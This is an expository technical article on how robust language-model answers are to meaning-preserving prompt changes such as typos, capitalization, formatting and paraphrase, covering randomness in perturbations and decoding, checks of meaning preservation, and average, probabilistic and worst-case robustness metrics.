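# Robustness of Language-Model Outputs to Fixed and Random Meaning-Preserving Input Changes

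## Meaning-preserving changes and the sources of randomness

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Users type a question or an instruction, called the prompt, and the model continues from there. Two people who want to know the same thing rarely type it the same way. For example, one might leave out the question mark and the other might make a typo. A model is robust to such changes if its answers stay equivalent as long as the prompt's meaning stays the same. The changes considered here are ordinary and non-malicious. Attackers search for the change that does the most harm, but everyday changes are not chosen to do harm, and they sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one.

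*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model's answer changing with the form of a question. The researchers gave Llama2-chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, a short passage on differentiable functions and asked "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?", all in lowercase. The model incorrectly answered yes, and did so again when the first letter was capitalized. When the question mark was also removed, it correctly answered no. It also answered no when the whole question was in capitals, but yes to two paraphrases. The researchers had set the model to choose its most likely continuation every time, so the differences probably came from the form of the question rather than from random sampling.

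A random typo can have the same effect. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), an IBM Research paper on a tool that alters test questions, includes an example in which a model correctly answered "flexible" to the multiple-choice science question "What best describes skin?" When the tool changed the question to "Whaft best describeSS skin?", the model chose "brittle". This is one of twelve cases that Tran selected because the answer went from right to wrong, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

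Both edits are perturbations, changes to the input text that are meant to leave its meaning and the correct answer unchanged. Putting a sentence into capitals is a fixed perturbation because the same sentence always yields the same altered text. The typo rule is a random perturbation. It picks one altered text, called a draw, from the very large number it could have produced, and a different draw might have left "flexible" in place.

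### From prompt to answer

Before a model processes a prompt, a piece of software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks, runs of spaces. An ordinary word may be one token and its misspelling several. From the sequence of tokens the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities for the next token:

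$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the token with the highest logit, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across tokens.

Decoding is the step that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token each time, and people usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. Sampled decoding picks a token at random in proportion to its probability. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and then computes the probabilities for the next one.

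The decoding method affects how much a small change in the input changes the output. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can answer only "yes" or "no", with logits of 2.0 and 1.8. At temperature 1, it gives "yes" a probability of 55%. If removing a question mark lowers the logit of "yes" to 1.7, that probability falls to 47.5%. Under sampling, the change would be hard to notice. Under greedy decoding, the answer switches from always "yes" to always "no". Greedy decoding removes the randomness from the output, but when two answers are nearly tied, it can turn a small change in their logits into a complete reversal.

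Studies differ in how they determine a model's answer. Ackerman and colleagues compare the generated text with the correct answer. In the cases that Tran lists, the model generates no text. The scoring software computes the probability that the model assigns to each answer option and selects the most probable one. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) uses the logits of the first answer token. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a suite that applies perturbations to existing benchmarks, lets the model reason in free text and then extracts the option letter from a marked field. The more text a model generates before its answer, the more steps there are at which a different token could lead to a different answer.

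A benchmark is a collection of items, each consisting of a question and its gold answer, the answer that counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right. A run here means one submission of one prompt to the model, although reports on experiments often use "run" for a pass through a whole benchmark. Ten runs of the same item are no substitute for ten items, because they show how steady the model is on that item but almost nothing about how it does on others.

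### Where variation enters

Someone who tests a model on altered prompts makes one choice and then, often, rolls dice twice.

The experimenter chooses the perturbation and its settings. In Brittlebench, the padding rule puts five copies of a character, such as a quotation mark, before and after the prompt. The typo rule has a per-word and a per-character probability, both 0.5 by default. Lowering these probabilities changes the rule, even though it is still called "typos". Tran complains that, across the field, each research group has written its own version of "typos", so perturbations with the same name may make different edits.

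If the rule is random, the resulting text also depends on the draw. Another rule in Brittlebench inserts a run of one to ten spaces after each character with probability 0.1, which gives eleven possibilities per character. The question "What best describes skin?" has 25 characters, so this rule alone can turn it into about $10^{26}$ possible texts. Experiments test only a handful of these, and often just one.

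The last source of randomness is sampled decoding, which can produce different answers when the same prompt is run twice. This run-to-run variation is not caused by the perturbation, but in a table of results it looks just like an effect of it.

Four symbols keep these apart:

- $x$ is the original input of a benchmark item.
- $p$ is the perturbation, settings included, and $p = 0$ stands for the unaltered text.
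- $k$ is the draw.
- $r$ is the run.

The perturbation and the draw determine the altered text, $T_p(x, k)$. The model's output is $A(x, p, k, r)$. Where only correctness matters, $Y(x, p, k, r)$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the perturbation is fixed, $k$ has no effect, and if the model is perfectly repeatable, $r$ has no effect. A flip is an item for which $Y$ under the perturbation differs from $Y$ at $p = 0$. The skin question flips from 1 to 0, and the question about derivatives flips from 0 to 1 when it is put in capitals.

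Romanou and colleagues use a closely related notation, $Y(D, P, R)$, for data item, perturbation condition and inference run, with no separate term for the draw. In their main results they apply each perturbation once per prompt, so $P$ covers both the rule and the single text it happened to produce. They also make only one run per prompt, and they note that this counts run-to-run variation under the perturbation, so the share they attribute to wording is an upper bound. Zhou and colleagues instead generate 200 altered versions of each example, enough to examine both the average over $k$ and the scatter around it.

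Paraphrases fit the scheme, but their randomness can come from another language model. Romanou and colleagues generate theirs with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which may produce different wording if asked again. Once the researchers store the paraphrases in a file, everyone can test the same text, though it is still a single random draw from the paraphrases GPT-4o could have written.

### Four things that "deterministic" can mean

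The word turns up all over this literature, and it can attach to different parts of $A(x, p, k, r)$.

The word "deterministic" can describe the perturbation rule, as it does in the usual contrast between deterministic and stochastic perturbations. Lowercasing is deterministic in this sense because $T_p(x, k)$ is the same text for every $k$.

Tran uses "deterministic" to describe a random rule with a known seed, the number that starts a random generator. The tool's "deterministic" tier contains its typo rules, and the claim is that the same text, rule, settings and seed always give the same result. Tran checked this with 20 repeats at each of five seeds and found no exception among 63 perturbations. This helps anyone who wants to repeat an experiment, but a conclusion about typos must still account for their randomness, because fixing the seed fixes one $k$ and leaves unknown what results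 the other $10^{26}$ texts would have given. The tool's default seed is 0, so a user who never changes it always gets the same draw.

Decoding is another source of randomness. People call a model deterministic when it decodes greedily, but the term describes only $r$. Romanou and colleagues assume "approximately deterministic decoding" in their derivation, and "approximately" is appropriate because a hosted model can return different outputs even at temperature 0.

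The remaining use concerns averages. Take some quantity inside the model, say the logit $m$ of the correct answer, and average it over all the draws of a random perturbation. The difference from its value on the clean prompt is

$$b(x, p) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[m(T_p(x, k))\big] - m(x).$$

For a given model, input and rule, $b$ is a fixed number, and in that sense it is the deterministic part of a random effect. Zhou and colleagues, whose theory depends on this quantity, instead call it a "systematic expected shift" or perturbation-induced bias. Their terms are better because no individual draw has to show the shift. If half the typos raise the logit by 1 and the other half lower it by 3, then $b$ is $-1$, although no typo produces a change of $-1$.

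The same experiment can be fixed in one sense and random in another. Putting the input in capital letters follows a fixed rule, but sampled decoding still makes the output random. If typos are drawn with seed 0 and decoding is greedy, every step repeats exactly, but the result still depends on which typos were drawn. It is safer to use "fixed" for a rule, "seeded" for a repeatable draw, "greedy" for decoding and "systematic shift" for a change in an average.

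### What counts as leaving the meaning alone

All of this assumes that the perturbation did not change the question. If it did, a different answer may be correct, and counting it as fragility is a mistake. Researchers use at least three criteria to judge whether an edit preserves meaning, and some edits meet one but not another.

Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as meaning-preserving if the gold answer stays the same and the input keeps all the information needed to reach it. Changes of style or politeness therefore qualify. The criterion suits a benchmark, which scores outputs against an answer key, and it leads their typo rule to leave equations unchanged. It also makes neutrality depend on the task. Lowercasing is neutral for a question about skin but not for one about which words in a sentence need a capital.

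Alternatively, a change can be considered meaning-preserving if a reader would take the two texts to mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues describe their prompts as equivalent "to a human reader", and Tran has an LLM compare the meaning of the two texts. This test is sometimes stricter than checking that the gold answer stays the same. For example, Brittlebench includes perturbations that put a persona or an emotional appeal before the question, which don't change the gold answer. When Tran gave the LLM judge edits of the same type, it often classified the meaning as changed. Tran considers this reasonable because the edited message contains something new. Ackerman and colleagues go further in one of their datasets by adding an unrelated passage next to the relevant one, which leaves the gold answer the same even though the two prompts are not synonymous.

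Typos can fail the reader's test in the opposite way, by removing meaning. For example, people type Japanese through an input method editor (IME), software that converts keystrokes into characters, so one wrong key can produce an entirely different string. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) describes a case where 単語 ("word") became the meaningless 派n後, which made the question hard to interpret. The study also describes a question that a model answered correctly even though its meaning had changed substantially, so a correct answer doesn't prove that an edit preserved meaning. When accuracy drops under typos like these, part of the drop may reflect information missing from the prompt rather than a fault in the model.

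Embedding similarity is the easiest of the three criteria to apply. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Romanou and colleagues report an average of 0.962 between original and altered prompts, excluding paraphrases. This suggests that the changes did not grossly damage the prompts, but it is weak evidence that they preserved meaning. Two long questions that differ by a single "not" can score high because they share nearly all their words, and an average can hide the few pairs in which the meaning changed in an important way.

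### How well perturbations pass

Romanou and colleagues focused their check on the four word-level perturbations most likely to do damage: typos, deleted stop words (small words such as "of" and "the"), merged words and split words. For each perturbation on each of six benchmarks, they had GPT-5 judge 100 pairs of original and altered questions. It flagged a pair if the change had altered or removed crucial information, so that the question no longer led reliably to the same gold answer. It flagged 5 of the 2,400 pairs, which gives the headline figure of 99.8% preserved.

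The five failures occur where the logic depends on small words or symbols, for instance when a split breaks up "greater than" or when losing "of" or "to" makes a relation between quantities ambiguous. All of them fall within two benchmarks and two perturbation types, so they affect at most four of the 24 combinations. The average failure rate in those combinations is at least 1.25%, which is still low but no longer negligible for a benchmark of mathematical questions.

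Three expert annotators also labelled 35 pairs per combination, and their labels suggest that more edits changed the meaning than the LLM judge found. The annotators agreed with one another on 89.2% of cases, and any disagreement means that at least one of them saw damage. They agreed with the judge on 94.0%. Because the judge flagged only 5 pairs in 2,400, most of the other 6% must be pairs that the annotators marked as altered and the judge passed. If the annotated pairs resemble the rest, the human pass rate for these four perturbations is nearer 94% than the judge's 99.8%. Most of the edits would still be fine, but where a model loses only two or three points of accuracy under typos, a few per cent of damaged questions could explain a good part of the loss.

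Tran's figures look much lower at first sight. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B judged 313 pairs, giving three verdicts on each. It found the same meaning in every pair from the formatting and padding families, and in 74% of the pairs with word-level noise. For the control perturbations, which do change the content, such as by adding hidden instructions, the rate was 15%.

The gap between 0.74 and 99.8% mostly reflects differences in method rather than a disagreement about typos. Romanou and colleagues asked whether the gold answer survives, while Tran asked whether the meaning is the same, which is a stricter test. Tran's word-level family is also broader, including synonyms and confusable words ("their" for "there"). All 313 of Tran's pairs come from only six hand-picked inputs, so one awkward sentence can change a family's rate substantially. Tran says that the numbers illustrate the checking procedure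 and do not rank the perturbations. The contrast with the control is more reliable, since it shows that the judge does not accept every pair.

Tran pairs the verdicts with edit distance, the amount of character-level change between two texts, because a verdict of "same" means little if the texts are almost identical. The median normalised distance ran from 0.13 for the character family to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the texts did differ on the surface. Tran prefers edit distance to embedding similarity because embedding similarity tracks the judge's verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57), while edit distance is "nearly orthogonal" to them. However, the correlation for edit distance is −0.37, which is weaker but not negligible, and texts that changed more tended to get fewer verdicts of "same".

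### What an LLM judge can miss

One of Tran's examples shows the problem. The input asks what the capital of France is, the rewrite begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge's verdict is "same". The paper prints only those opening words, so the full rewrite may preserve the meaning, but a question that starts with "why did" normally asks for a reason, not the name of a city.

Language models are good at recovering the intended sentence from a damaged one, which can make them too lenient when judging whether an edit preserves meaning. If a model judge silently repairs a damaged "greater than" while comparing the two texts, it will approve an edit that leaves a weaker model or a hurried person with an ambiguous question. In the Brittlebench check, humans objected to more edits than the model judge did, as one would expect if this were happening, but the published numbers cannot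 confirm the cause.

The judges' independence is also a concern. GPT-5 judges the word-level edits in Brittlebench and is also one of the models tested. GPT-4o both writes and judges the paraphrases, and models are known to favour their own text. Human raters also scored those paraphrases highly, with about 98% of ratings at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and the judge matched the rounded human average in 83.3% of cases. But matching is easy when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5. The rank correlation between judge and humans, which depends on ranking better paraphrases above worse ones, was only 0.447.

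A check without any judge is possible. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), a study of whether models keep to an answer when the surrounding context changes, counts correct answers before and after the perturbation and takes the difference,

$$\Delta = \#\text{correct}_{\text{perturbed}} - \#\text{correct}_{\text{original}}.$$

If the added text gave away answers or contradicted the questions, $\Delta$ should be mostly positive or mostly negative across models. On high-school statistics questions, it centred near zero for 26 models. According to the study, this is evidence against a systematic bias but does not prove that each perturbation is neutral.

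A $\Delta$ near zero does not show that a perturbation preserves meaning, because gains and losses cancel. Tran reports that swapping confusable words barely changes the net score of any model tested, even though around fifty of each model's answers change. A $\Delta$ well below zero does not show that the meaning changed either, since a model can also fail on an edit that every reader finds harmless. The count can reveal an edit that leaks or contradicts the answer, but a person has to read an altered question to decide whether it still means the same thing.

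## What fixed changes and random changes each reveal

How much one test of a meaning-preserving edit can show depends on how many different texts the editing rule could have produced.

### How the changes are made

The perturber tool described by Tran makes both kinds of change through a single function, `perturb(text, name, params, seed)`, which returns the altered text. Each call applies exactly one of 68 perturbations. Each perturbation has a `seed_sensitive` flag that marks whether the seed affects the result. Tran checked the flags against the tool's behaviour on a small set of texts, and they matched.

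The output of a fixed rule doesn't depend on the random seed. Typical examples are putting the whole text in capitals, replacing runs of spaces with tabs, turning straight quotation marks into curly ones, and changing American spellings to British ones. A fixed rule can still have settings, such as the column width at which it wraps lines.

Random rules need a seed because chance determines where they apply and often what they change. Some insert a space inside a word or double the space between some words. Others imitate typing errors. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early robustness benchmark for models that write computer code, set the probability of a typing error at 0.05 per character to keep the text looking natural. One of its examples asks for words that "are ar leasy 4 characters long". For random capital letters, it used a probability of 0.35.

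The number of texts that a random rule can produce also depends on the input. Another rule in ReCode picks a loop in the code at random and rewrites it as a different type of loop. If the code contains only one loop, every draw makes the same change, so the rule behaves like a fixed one for that item.

Prompt formats fall between fixed and random changes. A format determines details such as whether the prompt introduces the question with "Question:" or "QUESTION -", and whether letters or numbers label the answer options. Each format is a fixed rule, but it belongs to a family of possible formats. A hypothetical family with four separators, three label styles and two kinds of spacing has 24 formats. An experimenter who tries all 24 knows the exact average and worst result for the questions tested. One who picks a single format has in effect drawn one sample from the family, even though nothing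 in the experiment looks random. Tran cites work by Sclar and colleagues (2024) in which formatting alone produced large spreads in accuracy.

Randomness is harder to describe when another language model writes the paraphrases. Sixteen of perturber's rewrites send the text to a model with an instruction, such as to simplify it or change its register. Tran calls these rewrites "best-effort" and excludes them from the guarantee that the same seed gives the same text. An experimenter can set the probability of a typo, but the probability of each possible rewording depends on the paraphrasing model and can change when the provider updates that model. Tran also warns that a free paraphrase can improve accuracy, presumably because the new wording is sometimes clearer.

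A paraphrase written by a model can be a fixed change. ReCode includes back-translation, in which a neural translation model translates an English sentence into German and back. Wang and colleagues note that this step contains no randomness, so the same sentence always comes back in the same new wording.

Perturber has no command for combining perturbations, so the caller feeds the output of one call into the next. The order can change the result. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging first gives "helloworld", which capitalizing turns into "Helloworld". A later step can also erase an earlier one, as when lowercasing a text removes the random capitals just added. Researchers who test "typos plus capitals" therefore have to state the order as well as the settings.

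### One effect or a distribution of effects

With a fixed rule and greedy decoding, one run shows whether each item flips, apart from the small irregularities of hosted models. Wang and colleagues give an example with CodeGen-16B-mono, a 16-billion-parameter code model. The model correctly completed a function that squares some entries of a list, cubes others and leaves the rest unchanged. After a fixed rule added one empty line to the end of the prompt, the model left out the branch for the unchanged entries, and the function was wrong.

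This result doesn't depend on a random draw, so anyone with the same model and prompt should be able to reproduce it. It doesn't show what would happen with two empty lines, or with an empty line somewhere else. The effect on each tested item is exact, but the average over a benchmark is still an uncertain estimate of how the rule would affect other questions.

For a random rule, let $q(x)$ be the probability that a draw flips item $x$. Suppose that $q = 0.1$ for some question, so that 10% of all possible typo versions change its answer from right to wrong. One draw will miss this 90% of the time. With $s$ independent draws, the chance that at least one of them flips the item is

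$$1 - (1-q)^s.$$

This gives 41% for five draws and 65% for ten, with the same model and question in every case.

The formula also shows that a few random draws without a flip are weak evidence of robustness. If five draws all leave the answer unchanged, the flip probability could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Zhou and colleagues generate 200 altered versions of each example. If none of those flipped the answer, the upper limit would fall to about 1.5%.

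The mean over draws gives the average effect. A high quantile of the drop describes the worst draws. For example, only 5% of draws cause a drop larger than the 95th percentile. Quantiles are useful for quantities that can take many values, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. For a single right-or-wrong answer, there is little to report beyond $q$.

The worst result among random draws can't be interpreted without knowing the number of draws. For a quantity on a continuous scale, the worst of $s$ draws falls on average at the $s/(s+1)$ quantile, which is roughly the 83rd percentile for five draws and the 91st for ten. The worst of five draws is therefore usually milder than the 95th percentile.

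### What a single draw per item can establish

Most studies make one draw per item, and for a benchmark average this is better than it sounds. Take 500 items that the model answers correctly in their original form, each with a 10% chance to flip. One draw per item will flip 50 of them on average. The number varies by chance from one set of draws to another, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 6.7$ items. As a share of 500 items, this is a standard error of

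$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{500}} \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. A measured drop of 10 points could easily have been 9 or 11 with another seed, but hardly 3 or 20. If the items differ in how fragile they are while the average stays at 10%, the error from the draws is smaller still.

Making five draws per item would cut this error to 0.6 points. If only the average matters and more questions are available, though, the extra model calls are better used on new questions. Each new question adds another random draw and also reduces the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

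The calculation assumes that each item gets its own independent draw, and two common practices break this assumption. One is choosing a single prompt format for the whole benchmark. All 500 items then share one draw, so the format's chance effect on the score does not average out.

The other practice is to give each item its own seed, such as one computed from its row number. Perturber restarts its random generator from the given seed before every call. If a test passes seed 0 for every question, all the questions get their typos from the same sequence of random numbers, and questions that begin alike may get the same typo in the same place. Chance effects then average out less than the formula assumes. Separate seeds avoid this and are just as repeatable.

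One draw per item can be enough to estimate the average accurately, but it provides very little information about individual questions. In the example above, the first seed flips about 50 items. A second seed also flips about 50, but only about five items flip under both. A list of "fragile questions" compiled from the first seed would therefore consist mostly of questions that flipped because of the particular typo they received.

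Close rankings are unreliable for a similar reason. Suppose typos flip 10% of one model's answers and 11% of another's. With independent draws on 500 items, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a single seed will put the models in the wrong order about three times in ten. If both models get the same altered texts, some of the random error may cancel, but how much depends on whether the same typos flip both models' answers.

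The phrase "worst of five seeds" can also accurately describe two different calculations on the same data. One takes the worst draw for each item and then averages over items, which gives 41% in the running example. The other computes the flip rate of the whole benchmark for each seed and reports the highest of the five rates, which gives about 11.6%.

### Forty-one models and one seed

These limits matter for interpreting one of the larger recent comparisons, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, July 2026). Ganesh, Dozier and Seals tested 41 freely downloadable models, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, on sorting requests to a voice assistant by intent. For example, "Set an alarm for 7am" gets the label for setting an alarm. The robustness test used 500 English requests from the MASSIVE dataset, greedy decoding and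 a single seed (0). Two of the changes were fixed (lowercasing and removing punctuation) and two were random (character-level typos and swapping neighbouring words). The analysis concentrated on the 28 models that classified more than 30% of the unaltered requests correctly, since a model that is almost guessing has little accuracy to lose.

The performance drop from lowercasing was 0.0 for all 28 models. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that lowercasing is a "non-issue" for this task.

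Lowercasing left every model's total exactly the same. That would be surprising across 14,000 answers (28 models answering 500 requests each) if the text had really changed. A simpler explanation is that the requests were already in lowercase. *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, prints examples such as "what is the temperature in new york". If most of the 500 requests have this form, lowercasing returned them unchanged, and greedy decoding gave the same answers to the same prompts. The printed examples don't prove that the whole dataset is in lowercase, but a count of the requests the rule altered would show whether this explanation is right. Until then, the unchanged totals are weak evidence that the models can cope with a change of case.

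Removing punctuation changed accuracy by an average of only 0.24 points, an effect Ganesh and colleagues describe as statistically noisy. Because the rule is fixed and decoding is greedy, that noise can only come from the choice of requests. Repeating the test on the same 500 requests would give the same result.

Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most. Typos lowered scores much more, and the size of the drop varied widely between models. The published drops range from 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct at 11.7 and a version of Llama-3.1-8B at 6.9.

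Ganesh and colleagues state that these four figures are percentage points, not relative changes, but accuracy on 500 requests can only move in steps of 0.2 points, and none of the figures is a multiple of 0.2. All four are consistent with relative drops. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 312 of the original requests right, and losing 4 of those is a relative drop of 1.3%. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, losing 42 of 359 is 11.7%, and for the DeepSeek model, losing 67 of 259 is 25.9%. The Llama figure fits the instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which losing 22 of 321 is 6.9%. If this reading is correct, the drops are 0.8, 8.4, 13.4 and 4.4 percentage points, and the range across models is about half as wide as published.

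On either reading, the large differences are too large for the choice of seed to explain. Even on the smaller figures, the two Qwen models are 7.6 points apart, about four times the standard error of 1.9 points worked out above. The ranking of models only a point or two apart means little. The claim that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the most robust of the 28 is also uncertain, because the model with the smallest measured drop probably got there partly by luck. Ganesh and colleagues say that they tried only one seed and that their result is not a general guarantee.

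They also recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for users who make many typos, but whether it is more accurate than Qwen2-7B-Instruct on such input depends on the units of the reported drops. If the drops are percentage points, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets 61.1% right under typos and Qwen2-7B-Instruct gets 60.1%. If they are relative, the figures are 61.6% and 63.4%, so Qwen2-7B-Instruct is more accurate despite its larger drop. Both gaps are small enough that another seed could reverse them. Users who make typos care about the accuracy that remains, so a small drop from a lower starting point may not help them.

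Ganesh and colleagues also write that accuracy on clean input does not predict robustness to typos. Their main evidence is this same pair of models, where the one with the highest clean accuracy of all loses about nine times as much as the other. The pair shows that high clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness, but a correlation across all 28 models is needed to determine whether the two are related.

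### ReCode and the worst of s draws

Code is convenient for testing robustness because a computer can run the model's answer and check whether it works. In ReCode, Wang and colleagues used this to define a family of scores based on the worst result among several random draws. For each problem and each perturbation, they create $s$ altered prompts. The model counts as robust on that problem only if its code passes the tests for all $s$ prompts.

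The main score, Robust Pass, is the share of problems that meet this condition. With greedy decoding and one answer per prompt, it can be written in the notation used so far as

$$\mathrm{RP}_s@1 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,Y(x,p,k_1)\times Y(x,p,k_2)\times\cdots\times Y(x,p,k_s)\,\big].$$

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1. If $a(x)$ is the probability that the model solves problem $x$ after a random draw, the expected score with $s$ draws is the average of $a(x)^s$ over problems. With $s = 1$, this is ordinary accuracy under perturbation. Each further draw either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged.

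Robust Drop is the fall from the clean score to Robust Pass, divided by the clean score. Robust Relative counts the problems that the model solves with the clean input but fails on at least one draw, plus those it fails with the clean input but solves on at least one draw. Wang and colleagues include the second group because a model that succeeds only after a typo is also unstable.

To see how much $s$ matters, they raised it from 1 to 10 on CodeGen-16B-mono. Both Robust Drop and Robust Relative grew with $s$ and then began to level off. They grew most under changes to the written task description and to code syntax, where the rules can produce the largest number of different texts. Because the computation needed for testing rises in proportion to $s$, they recommend $s = 5$ as a balance between computation and the strength of the test.

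The choice of five draws is therefore based on a budget. The curve can look nearly flat at $s = 10$ while many rare failures remain undiscovered, and further draws could reveal more of them. For example, a problem that fails on 1% of draws has a 5% chance of being caught with five draws, a 10% chance with ten, and a 63% chance with a hundred.

The number of draws also affects the comparison between types of change. For their main results, Wang and colleagues pool all the perturbations in a category and count a problem as robust only if the model solves it under every draw of every perturbation. The category for task descriptions has seven random perturbations, which contribute up to five different texts each, and three fixed ones, which contribute one each, so a problem can have up to 38 texts. The category for code format, which covers things like tabs and empty lines, has one random perturbation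 and five fixed ones, so a problem has at most 10.

On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, CodeGen-16B-mono lost 58% of its clean score in the first category and 36% in the second. Part of that difference must come from the extra chances to fail. The finding that syntax changes do the most harm, with a loss of 71%, looks more secure because that category offers fewer texts than the one for task descriptions. The comparison is still imperfect because the prompts for format and syntax already include half of the solution, and those for task descriptions don't.

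The models in that experiment are long out of date, but researchers still use its scores. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies Robust Pass to a system that translates programs from C to Rust. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) keeps $s = 5$ and greedy decoding, and adds a less strict score that requires success on only some of the five prompts.

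Greedy decoding is important here because, with sampled decoding, the worst of five runs would make a model look sensitive to wording when its answers were only varying from run to run. A model that solves a problem in 80% of sampled runs would pass five in a row only 33% of the time, even if all five prompts were identical.

### Average-case, probabilistic and worst-case robustness

The scores so far measure different properties of the same set of possible texts. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares the three main options. The paper studies image classifiers, but its definitions also apply to text if a typo rule replaces the random image noise. For right-or-wrong answers, let $e(x)$ be the probability that the model answers item $x$ wrongly after a random draw.

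The mean of $e(x)$ over all items measures average-case robustness. It is how often people who make this kind of typo will get a wrong answer, and one draw per item is enough to estimate it.

Worst-case robustness counts an item as a failure if any allowed text leads to a wrong answer, however rare that text is. It is the natural measure when someone may be looking for a text that makes the model fail.

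Probabilistic robustness lies between the two. The user chooses a tolerance $\rho$ to suit the purpose at hand, and an item counts as a failure only if $e(x) > \rho$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the model must correctly answer at least 95% of the possible typo versions of a question. The score is the share of questions that meet this requirement.

The reason for the middle option is that a few rare cases can dominate the worst case. Robey and colleagues argue that training a classifier to withstand every possible disturbance makes it too conservative and lowers its accuracy on normal images. They instead trained for most disturbances and required correct answers on 99% of those around each picture in a standard image set. By that measure, their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points. Their experiments don't show whether rare failures play the same role in language models.

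The three notions can rank models differently. For example, suppose two hypothetical models answer every question correctly in its original form. Model A's answer to each question flips in 10% of draws. Model B's answers flip in every draw for 10% of the questions and never flip for the rest.

| Share of questions counted as failures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over draws | 10% | 10% |
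| At least one flip in 5 draws | 41% | 10% |
| At least one flip in 10 draws | 65% | 10% |
| More than 5% of draws flip the answer | 100% | 10% |
| More than 20% of draws flip the answer | 0% | 10% |
| Any possible draw flips the answer | 100% | 10% |

Models A and B are equally good on average, and a test with one draw per item could not tell them apart. A second draw would, because model B fails on the same questions again, while model A fails mostly on new ones. Model B is far better if each question is scored by its worst draw, but model A is flawless if a question passes with up to 20% of its draws wrong. A user who can retype a question would do well with model A, since a second attempt usually works. Retyping never helps with model B, but its failures are limited to a tenth of the questions, and a developer could find and fix them.

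Probabilistic robustness needs far more draws than the average does, because it requires a separate estimate of $e(x)$ for each question. To be 95% confident that a question fails on no more than 5% of draws, a tester needs 59 draws without a failure. The milder score in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* is a rough version of the same idea. If a model has to succeed on at least four of five prompts, a question with a 10% failure rate passes 92% of the time. The score is therefore a reasonable screen for serious fragility, but it can't establish that a failure rate is low.

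No practical number of random draws can establish worst-case robustness for a rule with $10^{26}$ possible outputs. The worst of $s$ draws gives only a lower limit on how many items can fail. A search guided by the model's responses, like an attacker's, would find more failures. Wang and colleagues left such searches out because they take a lot of computation and tend to produce unnatural text.

This difficulty disappears when the set of texts is small enough to test in full. In the earlier example, a tester can run all 24 formats and report the true worst one for each question. A fixed rule gives only one text to try, so the average-case and worst-case results are the same under greedy decoding.

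## How a surface change reaches the model's answer

Whether an experimenter changes the input by a fixed rule or a random draw, the model receives one particular text, and how that text was chosen does not affect the model's answer.

### One typo, step by step

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave the model a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked it for the word, "cygnet". They then added a typo to the definition by inserting a random letter or digit, which turned "young" into "youneg".

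The token sequence changes first. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. The merges are based on pairs that were frequent in a large body of text, so a common word like "young" is a single token. When an extra letter turns it into "youneg", the tokenizer produces "you" and "neg" instead. Both are ordinary tokens, and nothing marks them as parts of a misspelled word. The sequence is also one token longer, so "swan" moves one place to the right.

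The model replaces each token with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions to each position, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. In most current language models, information flows only from left to right. A typo therefore leaves the vectors before it unchanged but can alter every vector after it, including the last one in the prompt. The model computes the logits for the next token from that last vector.

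A changed word can affect what an attention head passes on in two ways, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, separate with a little algebra. Let $a_v$ be the share of attention that goes to part $v$ of the input, and let $u_v$ be the vector that the head takes from that part. With primes for the perturbed prompt, the change in the head's output is

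$$\sum_v a'_v u'_v - \sum_v a_v u_v = \sum_v (a'_v - a_v)\,u_v + \sum_v a'_v\,(u'_v - u_v).$$

The first sum on the right is the effect of attending to different places, and the second is the effect of different content in the same places. In the swan example, a head might give less weight to the misspelled word, or it might give the word the same weight but retrieve less information about age. Because of the second sum, attention weights alone can't fully explain a changed output, and Li and colleagues use attention only as a diagnostic.

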